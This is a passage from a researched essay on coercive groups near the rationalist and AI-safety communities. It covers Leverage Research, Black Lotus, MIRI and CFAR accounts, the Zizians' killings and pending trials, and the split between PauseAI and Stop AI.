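Aleph is also barred from using certain properties and from accepting gifts under a six-month order that took effect on September 21, 2026, the eighth such order against it. The commission's stated reason, in 公安審査委員会's *談話* (2026), was that Aleph had left required information out of two reports. It also found that Asahara's second son secretly directs the group's affairs. The son denies this. He has sued the government over an attempted search of his home and told the court that he has "never been a member of Aleph", according to Jiji Press' *Ex-Aum Leader’s 2nd Son Seeks Damages from Govt* (2026).

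The current surveillance order runs out on January 31, 2027. On November 2 the agency asked for another renewal, and for the power to make the groups disclose how they raise money. The commission has granted all eight previous renewals.

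## Coercion at Leverage Research and Black Lotus

Asahara was having followers beaten before Aum killed anyone, but a group can seriously harm its members without ever attacking outsiders. Former members of two groups in or near the rationalist community, neither of which appears to have attacked an outsider, have described such harm. Leverage Research was an organization in Oakland, California, that hoped to improve the world by working out how the human mind functions. Black Lotus was a camp at Burning Man, the annual festival in the Nevada desert.

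### A plan to improve the world through psychology

Geoff Anders, who founded Leverage in 2011, says he planned his life in his teens. In *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0*, Lydia Laurenson (2026) describes his diagram of the plan, which has about ten boxes, starting with "Answer all philosophical questions" and ending with "Improve the world as much as possible". Anders told Jaan Tallinn, a software billionaire, that the world's worst problems persisted mainly for lack of insight into human behavior, not for lack of money or technology. Tallinn gave him $100,000, and the investor Peter Thiel later gave several hundred thousand more.

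Leverage was part of effective altruism from the beginning and hosted an early conference of the movement in its own house. Most members decided early on not to work on AI because they thought nobody could do so safely. But they also thought no other organization had a plan that could save the world, according to *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* (2021), an anonymous post by a friend of several members. The plan included taking over the US government, or even governing the world. Zoe Curzi, a former researcher who published an account of Leverage in 2021, wrote that her colleagues "genuinely thought" they would take over the US government (quoted in Read 2025).

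The plan relied on Connection Theory, which Anders had drafted while earning a doctorate in philosophy. It holds that people have certain basic goals and act to serve them. If so, a person can break a bad habit by finding and changing the belief that connects it to a goal. To find such beliefs, members drew diagrams of boxes and arrows, a method they called charting. They also practiced "belief reporting", in which a person firmly resolved to tell the truth and then said what they "really" believed.

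Some people found these techniques very helpful. Nevin Freeman, an early employee, charted the discomfort he felt when walking past strangers. He and a colleague traced it to his beliefs about how society decides that someone is creepy. They talked about those beliefs until he felt they had changed, and he was noticeably less anxious in public afterward. Another researcher charted her cluster headaches in 2016 and told Laurenson eight years later that she no longer lost days to them.

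Such stories are weak evidence for a theory, since people often seek help when a problem is at its worst and some would have improved anyway. Anders answered this objection by asking a colleague to imagine taking a pill that made him float off the ground, and then another that did the same. The colleague, he argued, would not need a controlled trial to believe the pills worked. Members concluded that they could skip ordinary scientific checks if they looked for very large effects, but the ones they found were mostly strong feelings and vivid images, which can be overwhelming without being evidence of anything. Luke Muehlhauser, who introduced Connection Theory to LessWrong readers and ran the Singularity Institute, said he had "many concerns" about Leverage's methods, according to a comment on *In Defense of Attempting Hard Things*.

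### How members came to depend on Leverage

About half the members lived in an apartment building that Leverage ran beside Lake Merritt in Oakland. Everyone on the payroll had regular sessions with a trainer, whose job *Common knowledge* sums up as "manager + therapist". The trainer judged employees' work and also gave them psychological treatment, which members called debugging. Curzi, quoted in Jessica Taylor's *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), wrote that people debugged their equals or subordinates but never their superiors. Bosses could therefore learn their employees' most private fears without revealing their own.

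Leverage also provided meals and transportation, handled its researchers' mail, and looked after people when debugging brought on a mental health crisis. Members mostly dated each other, and some foreigners' visas depended on their jobs. Most of these arrangements were convenient or kind, but together they meant that a member who quit could lose a home, an income, a therapist and a partner at once. Brennan reports that some researchers felt helpless in the outside world after they left.

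Anders had relationships with employees. In April 2018 one of them discovered that he had secretly begun a romance with another colleague. He told Laurenson, in tears, that this was "the worst thing I've done". Many members believed that his romantic choices affected which projects got money.

Leverage asked members to sign agreements that barred them from publishing almost anything. One member received a stern reprimand for starting a personal blog on unrelated subjects without permission. Research groups also kept their work secret from each other, so the healthier groups could not see what was going wrong in others. Leverage later acknowledged that its policy had made ordinary conversation with outsiders harder than it had intended. Rationalists added to the problem by making members defend or apologize for Leverage at parties, so members went to fewer of them.

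Members knew about the danger of becoming a cult, and repeatedly watched a video called "How to Start a Cult" to learn the warning signs. They were free to leave, and some did. Emily Crotteau, who joined in 2015, considered leaving in 2018, but she expected things to get very bad and refused to abandon her colleagues. Several others told Laurenson that they cared about each other and wanted Leverage to survive, so they did things they believed were psychologically dangerous.

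### From metaphor to belief in demons

One of Leverage's funders introduced members to an energy healer in 2015 and, in 2017, to a man who taught "bodywork", a kind of therapeutic touch. Researchers combined bodywork with charting, hoping to reach parts of the mind they could not otherwise examine. By mid-2018 some people were screaming or convulsing after sessions and needed hours or days of help.

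Crotteau, who was considered gifted at bodywork, called a safety meeting on July 4. She had listed headaches, fever and fear among its side effects, and her colleagues added panic attacks and paralysis. She recommended slowing down. By her account, Anders rebuked her for making people less willing to experiment. He says he thought she and her friends were trying to monopolize the technique. He also had a reason to hurry, because bodywork impressed funders and he had promised Thiel the year before that Leverage would find or create ten "masters", people who excelled in their fields, within three years.

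According to Brennan, researchers first spoke of "demons" as a metaphor for mental habits that pass between people through facial expressions and other unconscious signals. This mild form of the idea is reasonable, since people do pick up each other's moods and mannerisms. Over time, many of the researchers became convinced that the occult was a real way to influence minds. Some decided that the things they sensed, which they called "intention objects", were contagious. James Dama, who had a doctorate in chemical physics, compared their spread to a virus's and held meetings with representatives of the subgroups to share information and contain the objects.

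Curzi's subgroup held debugging sessions of up to six hours to identify a "demon" that a rival group had supposedly planted in its members. She prayed for hours most nights, and wrote that she spent many months in "near constant terror at being mentally invaded". Colleagues told Tee Barnett, another member, that he was passing objects to them without knowing it. They asked him to stop seeing a good friend, but he refused and left the subgroup.

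Barnett could not defend himself against the charge, because his accusers claimed to sense something he could not. In the United Red Army's camp, too, only the leader could tell whether someone had passed. Freeman proposed a simple test for colleagues who said they could read people at a distance. They would say whether someone was standing behind a wall. They brought him examples of their successes, but he could always think of another way they might have gotten the information. He still believes they were investigating something real.

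Former members call the worst months of late 2018 the "Intention War". On June 30, 2019, Anders gathered everyone in a room where photographs of the staff hung in groups, told them that the organization no longer fulfilled its function, and took the pictures down. Most of the staff left Leverage.

### The dispute over what happened at Leverage

Many of Curzi's former colleagues support her decision to speak, but some dispute details of her account. One member of her working group told Laurenson that many of the details were "diametrically opposed" to what had happened. Curzi believed that at least one person had suffered a complete breakdown. Laurenson found the person she probably meant, who denied it, and a boss who said the person had worked normally. Their statements are better evidence than secondhand reports, though they do not settle the matter. Leverage's former head of operations,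 Cathleen, published a more favorable account, arguing that anyone who seriously explores the mind will probably discover strange things.

Laurenson hired professional fact-checkers, but she is a close friend of Dama's and thinks her own spiritual experiences resemble those at Leverage. Oliver Habryka, who interned at Leverage, thinks almost everything in her article is literally true but that it emphasizes the wrong things and is occasionally "dramatically wrong", according to *Lydia Laurenson The Inside Story of Leverage Research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

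Anders published the findings of an internal inquiry in 2022. It attributed many of the bad experiences to an intense and unusual project and to the inherent difficulty of psychological self-improvement. Dama and Crotteau, who took part, say it "whitewashed" what happened. Anders had led the organization, so the inquiry is poor evidence about his own responsibility. The changes he made are more informative, because they respond to much the same problems that critics describe. Leverage Research, which still exists on a smaller scale, says it introduced clear reporting lines, fixed working hours and a separation between work and personal life, partly to address the problems that ended its first version.

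### Black Lotus

Brennan found no single wrongdoer at Leverage, where a trainer who had broken someone down in a six-hour session might be having panic attacks herself. At Black Lotus, Brennan's interviewees blamed one man, the camp's leader, Brent Dill, whom Brennan calls an alleged rapist.

The camp used ideas from *Mage: The Ascension*, a role-playing game about magic, to encourage members to ignore social norms and take control of their lives. Dill supposedly understood these ideas best, which gave him a lot of control over the others. He taught that people are selfish and constantly deceive themselves, and that men act mainly to get sex and women to get resources for their children. If someone outside the camp was popular, Dill explained how that person was exploiting others, sometimes making up the evidence. One former member considered this the worst harm, worse than the sexual violations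 or the pressure to take drugs, because it took so long to trust people again. It also gave members a reason to distrust any outsider who might have helped them.

When a follower objected to something Dill had done, Dill asked several others to talk to that person. If three of them told Dill he was wrong and a fourth agreed with him, he sent only the fourth. The follower heard from one person who seemed independent and never learned what the other three thought.

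Dill also convinced some members that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he recovered from depression. They were consequentialists, who judge an action by its results, so they concluded that his recovery was worth almost any amount of their time and money. No one could check his claim, because the achievements were always in the future.

Members also remember good things. One had a dead-end job when Dill put him in charge of building the camp. He was soon working sixteen-hour days running a team of a dozen people, and found he was good at it. Another still treasures the experiences he had there when Dill was away.

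In *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research* (2021), a LessWrong discussion, one commenter alleged that people at CFAR had noticed Dill's bad behavior and let it continue. Another replied that, according to CFAR's public statement, its leaders had not known about Dill's abuses and took "quick and final action" once they did. CFAR had also admitted serious failures, including missing signs it should have noticed earlier. Anna Salamon, who had led CFAR, wrote that she should have been "much quicker on the uptake about Brent". She added that nobody she knew of was putting in the effort needed to protect a community of many hundreds, and that people disagreed about which safeguards were good ideas. An organization like CFAR could ban someone from its events, but it had no say over who entered private houses.

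### External work and inward-looking talk

Brennan interviewed ten people with ties to groups like these, as well as others who knew the rationalist community's early years. The interviewees included former partners and clients of Brennan's and the father of Brennan's child's best friend. The most revealing question was what a normal day had been like. People from troubled groups described talking endlessly about psychology and each other. One recalled "really tense ten-hour conversations" about whether eating the last chip showed an intention to let down one's comrades. People from healthier groups remembered practical things. One had started a novel, helped someone immigrate and once scrambled about thirty eggs in a wok.

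Inside Leverage, too, groups with practical goals, such as the one that founded the cryptocurrency company Reserve, were healthier than those that spent ten hours at a time debugging each other. CFAR also studies how people think, but it tested most new techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each and dropped those that did not seem to help.

Brennan offers two explanations. The first is that practical work either succeeds or fails, which corrects a group's mistaken beliefs, whereas hours of discussion can make any small conflict seem profound and impossible to solve. The second is that members of the troubled groups felt like heroes on whom the future depended, and that feeling is hard to keep up during dull practical work such as paperwork.

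The comparison within Leverage is the best evidence for this because its groups had the same founder and the same theory, but they differed in other ways. A former member who worked on Reserve has said that his good experience may have been unusual, partly because most of his friends in the area were outside Leverage. Those friends may have protected him as much as the work did. A group that is already quarreling will also spend more time discussing itself, so that discussion may be partly a result of the quarrels. Practical work also does not always protect people, since Black Lotus built a camp in the desert and Aum's chemists did practical work too.

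Members' alternatives outside the group also mattered. Many people in the troubled groups were poor, mentally ill or cut off from their families, and transgender people were particularly likely to join. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows members of many such groups, told Brennan that people's experiences of the same group can differ greatly, depending largely on whether they feel secure enough to push back or leave. But Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he moved into Benton House, the first rationalist group house, and his housemates helped him become more stable.

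Brennan's most controversial claim is that beliefs caused more of the harm than many academics accept. Events at Leverage give this some support. Without the belief in contagious objects, Barnett's colleagues would have had no reason to separate him from his friend, and Curzi would not have prayed for hours to be rid of demons. But the belief spread among people who lived together, slept with each other and depended on the same leaders for money. Former members may also prefer to think that ideas persuaded them, because that is less humiliating than having been worn down. The beliefs and the social conditions probably both mattered, but there were too few interviews to show how much each contributed, how common such groups are, or whether rationalists form more of them than other people do.

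### Jessica Taylor's account of MIRI and CFAR

After Curzi's essay appeared, some rationalists argued that their established institutions had good norms that prevented what it described. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, disagreed. She wrote that most of what people condemned at Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR.

In 2017 MIRI's leaders came to expect human-level AI sooner, and the organization became more secretive, telling researchers not to ask each other what they were working on. Colleagues discouraged Jessica Taylor from publishing an estimate of when such AI would arrive, saying that discussing the subject could bring it closer. Senior people debugged junior ones, and a CFAR instructor told her that the aim was to improve yourself until you became Elon Musk. That October, after taking psychedelic drugs, she had a psychotic break. She believed she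 was evil and had destroyed parts of the world, and she spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital. She asks whether this was surprising, given that she had heard for more than a year that a blog post could help end the world.

She counted at least three other people in the same social circle who were hospitalized. Another person, who had attended several CFAR events, became paranoid, attacked a mental health worker and hijacked her car. She thought Leverage had done better in one respect, because its members could discuss strange experiences openly. She wrote that people around MIRI who did so were told they were crazy and got worse in isolation.

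Nate Soares of MIRI replied that she was truthfully reporting what she remembered but had misunderstood some conversations. She recalled him saying that "we" must carry out a particular plan to make the future safe. He said that he had meant humanity, not MIRI, and that the plan was an example he was not very confident in. She added a link to his correction.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and rationalist blogger, thought Jessica Taylor was blaming the wrong people. In a comment on her post *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, he wrote that most or all of those who became psychotic had been close to the Zizians or to Michael Vassar, a former head of MIRI who considered the organization corrupt. Alexander accused Vassar's circle of encouraging paranoia and drug use, though he admitted he lacked hard evidence for some points. A commenter who had suffered a psychotic break in February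 2017 replied that Vassar had no part in causing it. Taylor also disputed Alexander's account in a later post.

Alexander was right that a shared social circle does not make MIRI responsible for an illness. But her description of MIRI's secrecy, which is the closest parallel with Leverage, does not depend on what caused her breakdown. Leverage was more extreme in other ways, and she acknowledged that MIRI put less time pressure on its staff. A man who stayed at Leverage for a couple of months in 2014 rated several organizations by how much they could distort a person's sense of reality. He gave Leverage about nine and none of the others more than seven. These are one visitor's impressions, and he left before the talk of demons began.

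Another commenter noticed that Alexander's charge against Vassar resembled Leverage's fear of demons, since both held that certain people could damage minds through conversation. Some rationalists were calling for Vassar's friends to cut him off. Alexander agreed that this was "very awkward", but said that nobody could talk about cults without accepting that some people have an unusual power over others.

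## The Zizians

The Zizians, a small offshoot of the rationalist community, were one of the two circles that Alexander blamed for the breakdowns near MIRI. Six people died violently between November 2022 and January 2025 in events linked to the group: a landlord, a married couple, a border agent and two of the group's associates. No court has convicted anyone of killing them.

The name comes from Ziz LaSota, a blogger whom the authorities describe as the group's apparent leader. The people it refers to reject the name, say they have no leader, and do not consider themselves members of a group. Courthouse News reports that prosecutors have not charged LaSota in any of the killings.

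### From the Bay Area to the box trucks

LaSota studied computer engineering in Alaska, interned at NASA and left a master's program in Illinois in 2014. She then moved to the San Francisco Bay Area to join the rationalists and effective altruists. She took the name Ziz from a character in *Worm*, an online serial novel. She often wore a black cape and called herself a Sith, after the villains of Star Wars.

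Rents in the Bay Area were very high, so LaSota and some friends lived on sailboats in the Berkeley Marina. In 2017 she began recruiting people for a "Rationalist Fleet", which would house them cheaply on the water. They bought a World War II-era tugboat and sailed it from Alaska to a harbor south of San Francisco. They couldn't manage the upkeep and eventually abandoned the boat, and some of them moved into trailers and converted box trucks.

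During these years LaSota turned against CFAR and MIRI. She and her associates accused them of discriminating against transgender women and of ignoring animals in their plans for an AI friendly to humans. They also alleged that donors' money was used to buy the silence of a former staff member who had accused MIRI's leaders of sexual misconduct and a cover-up. Those accusations remain unproven. The alleged payment angered LaSota's circle particularly because they saw it as giving in to blackmail, which they thought MIRI's own decision theory forbade.

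Anna Salamon of CFAR tried to keep LaSota out of a fellowship program because of her strange beliefs and her behavior at earlier events, but a committee overruled Salamon. After more staff members raised concerns, CFAR stopped inviting LaSota to anything.

### The 2019 protest and the anonymous warning

In November 2019, LaSota, Emma Borhanian, Alexander Leatham and a fourth person protested at a camp in Sonoma County where CFAR was holding an event. LaSota and Borhanian wore robes and masks, and some attendees felt threatened. After an emergency call, the police wrongly believed that the protesters were armed. A group of children was staying at the camp, so officers arrived in force. They arrested all four protesters, then mistook a maintenance worker for a fifth protester carrying a hatchet and sent in a SWAT team to evacuate the site.

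The protesters accused CFAR's staff of deliberately telling the police that they had weapons. They also sued the county in federal court, alleging that officers had arrested them wrongfully, used excessive force, withheld their medication and mocked them for being transgender. The court dismissed the suit.

An anonymous rationalist then published a warning, calling the group a cult and coining the word "Zizians." The author took the rationalists' side in the quarrel, so the name reporters and police now use came from an opponent, though that does not make the warning wrong.

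### The six deaths

By 2022 several of LaSota's associates were living in box trucks on a lot in Vallejo, northeast of San Francisco. The lot's owner, Curtis Lind, had kept a boat in the same harbor as the tug. The tenants allegedly stopped paying rent during the pandemic, and Lind sued them. He started carrying a pistol after one of them allegedly pulled a knife.

That August, Borhanian reported that LaSota had drowned in a boating accident. The authorities allege that LaSota faked her death to escape charges from the 2019 protest, according to WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026). Police found her alive in a Philadelphia hotel five months after Borhanian's report.

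On November 15, 2022, Lind, who was 80, was stabbed repeatedly and left with a sword through his body. He said that a group of people had called him over to fix a water leak and then attacked him. He lost an eye. He also shot Borhanian and Leatham, killing Borhanian. Prosecutors say that Borhanian, Leatham and a third tenant, Suri Dao, carried out the attack while facing eviction. VTDigger reports that a post on a rationalist forum listed all three as associates of the Zizians.

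The second and third deaths were those of Richard and Rita Zajko, aged 72 and 69, who died of gunshot wounds at home in Chester Heights, Pennsylvania, on New Year's Eve. It was the 30th birthday of their daughter Michelle, who had got to know LaSota that year and shared her grief over Borhanian. Police looking for the gun found LaSota in the Philadelphia hotel and arrested her for obstructing them. A court released her until trial, and she failed to appear in December 2023.

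Prosecutors now accuse Michelle Zajko of murdering both her parents. They allege that she took her mother to her childhood playroom and "executed her", according to ABC News' *Woman charged in 2022 New Year's Eve murder of parents* (2026). Zajko denies any part in the deaths. In a Maryland court filing written before she was charged, she suggested that her father might have killed her mother and then himself.

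Lind survived the sword attack and was due to testify about it, but on January 17, 2025, a man stabbed him to death outside his property. According to Open Vallejo's *Man accused of killing witness in Vallejo could face death penalty* (2025), prosecutors accuse Maximilian Snyder, a 22-year-old Oxford-trained computer scientist, of lying in wait for Lind to stop him from testifying. From jail, Snyder dictated to reporters a long letter to Yudkowsky, in which he said he had once been Yudkowsky's follower. Yudkowsky refused to read it, saying, "Audience should not be a reward for crime."

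Three days after Lind's murder, Border Patrol agents in northern Vermont stopped a car carrying Teresa Youngblut and Ophelia Bauckholt. Bauckholt was a German mathematician who had worked as a trader in New York. Federal agents had been watching the pair for several days, after a hotel employee reported that they were armed and dressed in black tactical clothing. Officers said a database showed that Bauckholt's visa had expired, though it was valid. In the shooting that followed, Bauckholt and an agent, David Maland, died, and Youngblut was wounded.

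Prosecutors say that Youngblut drew a gun and fired first, and that Bauckholt also tried to draw one. Youngblut has pleaded not guilty. Keays (2026) reported in *‘Substantial concerns’* that the defense told the court in July 2026 there were "reasons to question the accuracy and forthrightness" of the officers' accounts.

The last arrests came on February 16, 2025, in the mountains of western Maryland. James Broadwater found strangers dressed in black parked in box trucks near his home. They asked to stay, and he gave them until morning, but after talking to his wife he called the police. The state trooper who responded had just heard from a dispatcher about a news article on the Zizians. He arrested LaSota, Zajko and a third associate, Daniel Blank.

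### Beliefs about animals, brains and sleep

LaSota and her associates called themselves "vegan anarchotranshumanists". They opposed government, hoped that technology would free people from the limits of the body, and regarded veganism as an absolute duty, since they considered eating meat a grave crime against beings that can suffer. Their veganism also changed what they wanted from AI safety. Most people in the field hope to build AI that does what humans want, but the Zizians worried that this could produce a superintelligence serving a species that kills animals by the billion. Many vegans outside the group share this worry, and a person can hold it without supporting violence.

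LaSota also taught a much stranger theory of the mind, in which the two hemispheres of a person's brain can be something like separate people, with different values and even different genders, and one might be good and the other evil. She also claimed that transgender women were uniquely suited to AI safety research. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the main connection between the hemispheres, and in experiments the two halves of such patients' brains can respond separately. These results are not evidence that an intact brain contains two moral characters, or that an acquaintance can tell which is good. As with the "intention objects" at Leverage Research, nobody accused of having an evil half could disprove it.

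The group tried to apply this theory through sleep. Dolphins and some birds can rest half of the brain at a time, and LaSota's circle believed people could learn to do the same. They hoped this "unihemispheric sleep" would free the mind from habits imposed by society and strengthen their commitment to their cause. In practice it meant sleeping little, which impairs judgment. One person in the circle died by suicide in 2018, and an anonymous rationalist later blamed the practice. LaSota replied on her blog that the person had done the technique incorrectly, but she reportedly cited the death as proof that it worked in a conversation with Salamon.

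Other ideas came from the rationalists. Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel praises "heroic responsibility", which means taking responsibility for an outcome even when an authority is supposed to handle it. For most readers this is a reminder to follow up on an unanswered email or get a second medical opinion. In a group that believed everyone would soon die, and that the institutions working to prevent this were corrupt, the idea could justify nearly anything.

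### Timeless decision theory and blackmail

The most technical of the group's ideas was timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky set out in a 2010 paper. Under its main rival, causal decision theory, people should choose the action with the best effects and treat everything that has already happened as fixed. Under timeless decision theory, they should choose as if they were deciding what their way of reasoning produces wherever it occurs, including in the mind of anyone who has accurately predicted them.

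Suppose a blackmailer has a photograph that would cost his victim $10,000 if he published it, and he demands $1,000 to destroy it. He studies people beforehand and threatens only those he expects to pay. Under causal decision theory, the victim should pay once the demand arrives, since $1,000 is less than $10,000. But the blackmailer chooses his victims because they reason this way. If his predictions are perfect, he never threatens people who would refuse, so they lose nothing. Under timeless decision theory, the victim should therefore refuse.

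How well this works depends on how accurate his predictions are. If he publishes the photograph whenever someone refuses, the average losses are as follows.

| How often he predicts correctly | Average loss of a person who would pay | Average loss of a person who would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,000 | $0 |
| 95% | $950 | $500 |
| 80% | $800 | $2,000 |
| 50% | $500 | $5,000 |

With these amounts, refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer is right more than about 91% of the time. At 50% he is guessing, so a person's firmness does not deter him. Refusing does even worse against a blackmailer who threatens everyone, because it always costs $10,000, while paying always costs $1,000. The blackmailer would go out of business if everyone refused, as a defender of the theory could answer, but that helps only if enough other people reason the same way.

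LaSota and her associates took the theory to require absolute resistance to anything they regarded as a threat or a serious wrong. But refusing to pay a blackmailer is different from attacking him. Suppose that fighting back costs a further $100,000 in injuries and prison time and does not stop the photograph from coming out. If the blackmailer is a perfect predictor, this makes no difference, because he already leaves refusers alone. If he is right 95% of the time, the average loss rises from $500 to $5,500. The argument has some force where a reputation for violence might deter a blackmailer who knows he makes mistakes, but he has to know about the reputation and be free to choose another victim.

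Neither condition holds for most of the people the Zizians came into conflict with. A landlord who sues for unpaid rent did not pick his tenants by predicting who would give in. He gains from an eviction even if the tenants never change their behavior, because he gets his land back. Under the theory, an act is a threat only if a person does it solely to make someone else yield, so his lawsuit is not a threat. A border agent who stops a car over a visa record knows nothing about what the people inside have resolved to do. If they fight, more agents will come, because police respond to violence with greater force rather than looking for an easier target.

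A rule of always escalating also fails when two people follow it. If two drivers are heading for each other and each has resolved never to swerve, both die. People who use timeless decision theory have a reason to avoid such a rule, because the theory requires them to consider what happens when others reason as they do. The theory also doesn't specify what a person should value, so someone who thinks killing is wrong has to count that against any escalation that involves killing.

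### Explanations for the violence

Most of the people involved are transgender or nonbinary, but being transgender does not explain violence. Large numbers of transgender people, including many rationalists, have never attacked anyone. Prosecutors have suggested an eviction and a witness's testimony as motives for the two attacks on Lind, and neither has anything to do with gender. Some news coverage still treats gender as central to the case. The Washington Examiner's *‘Zizian’ ringleader accuses Trump admin of transgender ‘genocide’ in courtroom tirade*, for example, calls the group a "transgender death cult".

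Hostility toward transgender people is more reasonable to consider than the members' being transgender, because it is something that happened to them. People who have lost their families or expect the police to mistreat them have fewer places to turn, and a group that accepts them can become very important to them. A CFAR employee said LaSota sought out vulnerable, isolated transgender women. Leatham and LaSota have both told judges that the cases against them are part of a genocide of transgender people. These statements show how they see their situation now, after long periods in jail, but are much weaker evidence of what anyone was thinking in 2022.

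The police response in 2019 was badly mistaken, and it probably did harm. Open Vallejo's *How a California math genius spiraled into Zizian ideology and violence* (2025) describes Leatham as a promising mathematics student whose life began to unravel after the arrest. But the sleep experiments and the suicide came before the protest, so the group was already in trouble. The fourth protester, who was also arrested, has said they broke with the others in 2022, before the attack on Lind, and has not been linked to any killing. Bauckholt, Snyder and Youngblut were not arrested that day.

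Housing costs are most relevant to the violence in Vallejo. High rents led LaSota's friends to try living on boats, that plan failed, and the first fatal confrontation took place during a dispute over a cheap lot. If they had found somewhere affordable to live, they might never have met Lind. Poverty explains the later deaths less well. Bauckholt had been a well-paid trader, and no one has suggested that rent played a part in the deaths of the Zajkos.

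The role of mental illness is harder to judge. Lawyers or judges have questioned whether LaSota and Dao are competent to stand trial, but legal competence concerns whether a defendant can understand the proceedings and help with a defense at the time. It does not establish anyone's condition during an attack years earlier, and long imprisonment can make people worse. Severe lack of sleep can cause symptoms of psychosis in previously healthy people, so the group's practices may have contributed to any illness. Most people with psychotic illnesses are never violent.

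Isolation fits more of the cases. Friends say Bauckholt stopped speaking to them in the fall of 2023, and Youngblut did the same in May 2024. LaSota was officially missing or a fugitive much of the time from August 2022 on. People living this way hear few objections and have more to fear from ordinary encounters with the police. Snyder is the hardest case to explain by isolation because, as Brennan reported, he seems to have known LaSota mostly through her blog, though he and Youngblut were connected by a marriage license. If he is guilty, ideas he read online may have influenced him more than life inside a closed group.

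CFAR may have added to the isolation by excluding LaSota, which cut her off from people who disagreed with her and gave her a grievance. But CFAR was responding to conduct that had already alarmed several people, and an organization that runs workshops can hardly be expected to keep inviting someone its staff fear. The anonymous warning probably kept some readers away from her, but it may also have convinced those who stayed that the rationalists were their enemies.

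The group's ideas gave its members a reason to treat ordinary conflicts as tests of will, so Brennan's interviewees have a fair case when they blame beliefs more than isolation. Still, thousands of people have read about timeless decision theory without harming anyone, and none of the charges depends on it. If prosecutors are right, Lind's killer had a familiar motive, which was to silence the main witness to an earlier attack. Aum's leaders killed Taguchi for a similar reason, because he knew about a death they had hidden. The first confrontation in Vallejo may therefore explain more of what followed than any doctrine does.

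### The court cases in December 2026

In California, Dao and Leatham are charged with attempting to murder Lind and with murdering Borhanian. Lind fired the shot that killed Borhanian, but prosecutors argue that Dao and Leatham are responsible for her death because their attack led to it (Courthouse News, 2025). In December 2025 a judge suspended proceedings against Dao over competency concerns (Courthouse News, *Judge halts case against Zizian murder suspect over competency concerns*, 2025). Dao's lawyer says his client is not guilty. In October 2026 a judge added a charge against Leatham over an alleged attempt to escape while being taken to court. The trial is due to start in January 2027.

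Snyder faces a capital murder charge in a separate case and has pleaded not guilty, as Lacy reported in *A Zizian follower pleads not guilty to murdering Vallejo landlord*.

In the newest case, in Pennsylvania, the Delaware County district attorney charged Michelle Zajko on June 24, 2026, with two counts of first-degree murder and other offenses (Keays, 2026, *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged*). The evidence seems to be largely circumstantial. The district attorney said the investigation had found no "smoking gun", in Barmann's words (2026, *One of the Zizian Cult Members Has Now Been Charged With Murdering*). He also said the authorities do not believe Zajko acted alone (paNOW, 2026, *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings*). A Maryland trooper wrote in 2025 that Blank was under investigation for the same killings, but prosecutors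 have not announced any charge against him over them.

In Vermont, federal prosecutors are seeking the death penalty against Youngblut for Maland's murder. The defense complained in July 2026 that it had received only limited evidence after waiting 18 months. It was particularly worried about recordings on officers' personal phones, which the officers could delete (Vermont Business Magazine, *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence*, 2026). On September 28, Judge Christina Reiss held the first hearing in more than a year to settle these disputes (Keays, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*, 2026). Zajko also faces a federal charge in Vermont, for allegedly lying to a gun dealer when she bought weapons that prosecutors connect to the shooting. In her Maryland filings she says that agents murdered Bauckholt and framed Youngblut, and that the authorities arrested her and her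 friends to keep them from saying so.

LaSota, Zajko and Blank also face state charges in Maryland, including trespassing, gun offenses and possession of LSD with intent to distribute. By July 2025, LaSota faced 12 counts, Zajko 17 and Blank 15, according to VTDigger's *Three linked to Zizians want joint trial* (2025). The court moved the trial from February to June 2026 after Zajko fired her lawyer. Blank's lawyer has tried to separate him from the other two, arguing that he should not be in jail "because of the company in which he was arrested".

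LaSota's most serious charge is federal. A grand jury in Baltimore indicted her in June 2025 for possessing guns and ammunition as a fugitive, which carries up to 15 years in prison. The Banner reported that she pleaded not guilty that November after refusing to stand for the judge. She has asked the court to dismiss the charge under the Second Amendment.

In March 2026 LaSota's lawyer, Gary Proctor, asked for a competency evaluation. He told the court that she could not follow the proceedings and had accused a judge of belonging to an organized crime ring, according to Courthouse News. Judge James Bredar ordered the evaluation, the Associated Press reported. At the same hearing LaSota said she wanted to represent herself. By November 12 she had been allowed to, as Fenton (2026) reported in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*. A judge cannot allow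 this unless the defendant is competent to stand trial, so the court has presumably found her competent.

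## Stop AI and the attacks on AI companies, 2025 and 2026

The Zizians quarreled with organizations trying to make AI safe, whereas the activist groups PauseAI (founded in 2023) and Stop AI (founded in 2024) protest against the companies that build it. Both activist groups forbid violence. In November 2025 a co-founder of Stop AI disappeared after allegedly assaulting a colleague and threatening the staff of OpenAI. Five months later a young man who had posted messages on PauseAI's server allegedly tried to kill OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. There is no evidence that either man acted for a group.

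### The split between PauseAI and Stop AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to humanity, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful AI systems. The letter inspired the name of PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht, the Netherlands, that May. The group held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Goldman (2026) reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that PauseAI now has local chapters around the world and that the institute is its largest single funder. PauseAI US is a separate organization. Its director, Holly Elmore, has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and used to work on wild animal welfare at a think tank.

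PauseAI forbids its activists to break the law. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had both been involved in it, wanted to use civil disobedience, as Reichstadter had in 2022 when he climbed a bridge in Washington, D.C., to protest against the Supreme Court's ruling on abortion. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. In 2024 the two men founded Stop AI, which is based in Oakland, California, and wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do.

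Members of Stop AI blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, and police arrested several of them. The group's best-known moment came during their prosecution, in November 2025, when a member of the defense team served Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a theater with the basketball coach Steve Kerr. A judge had ordered Reichstadter to stay away from OpenAI's property, and in early December he went to jail for allegedly violating the order.

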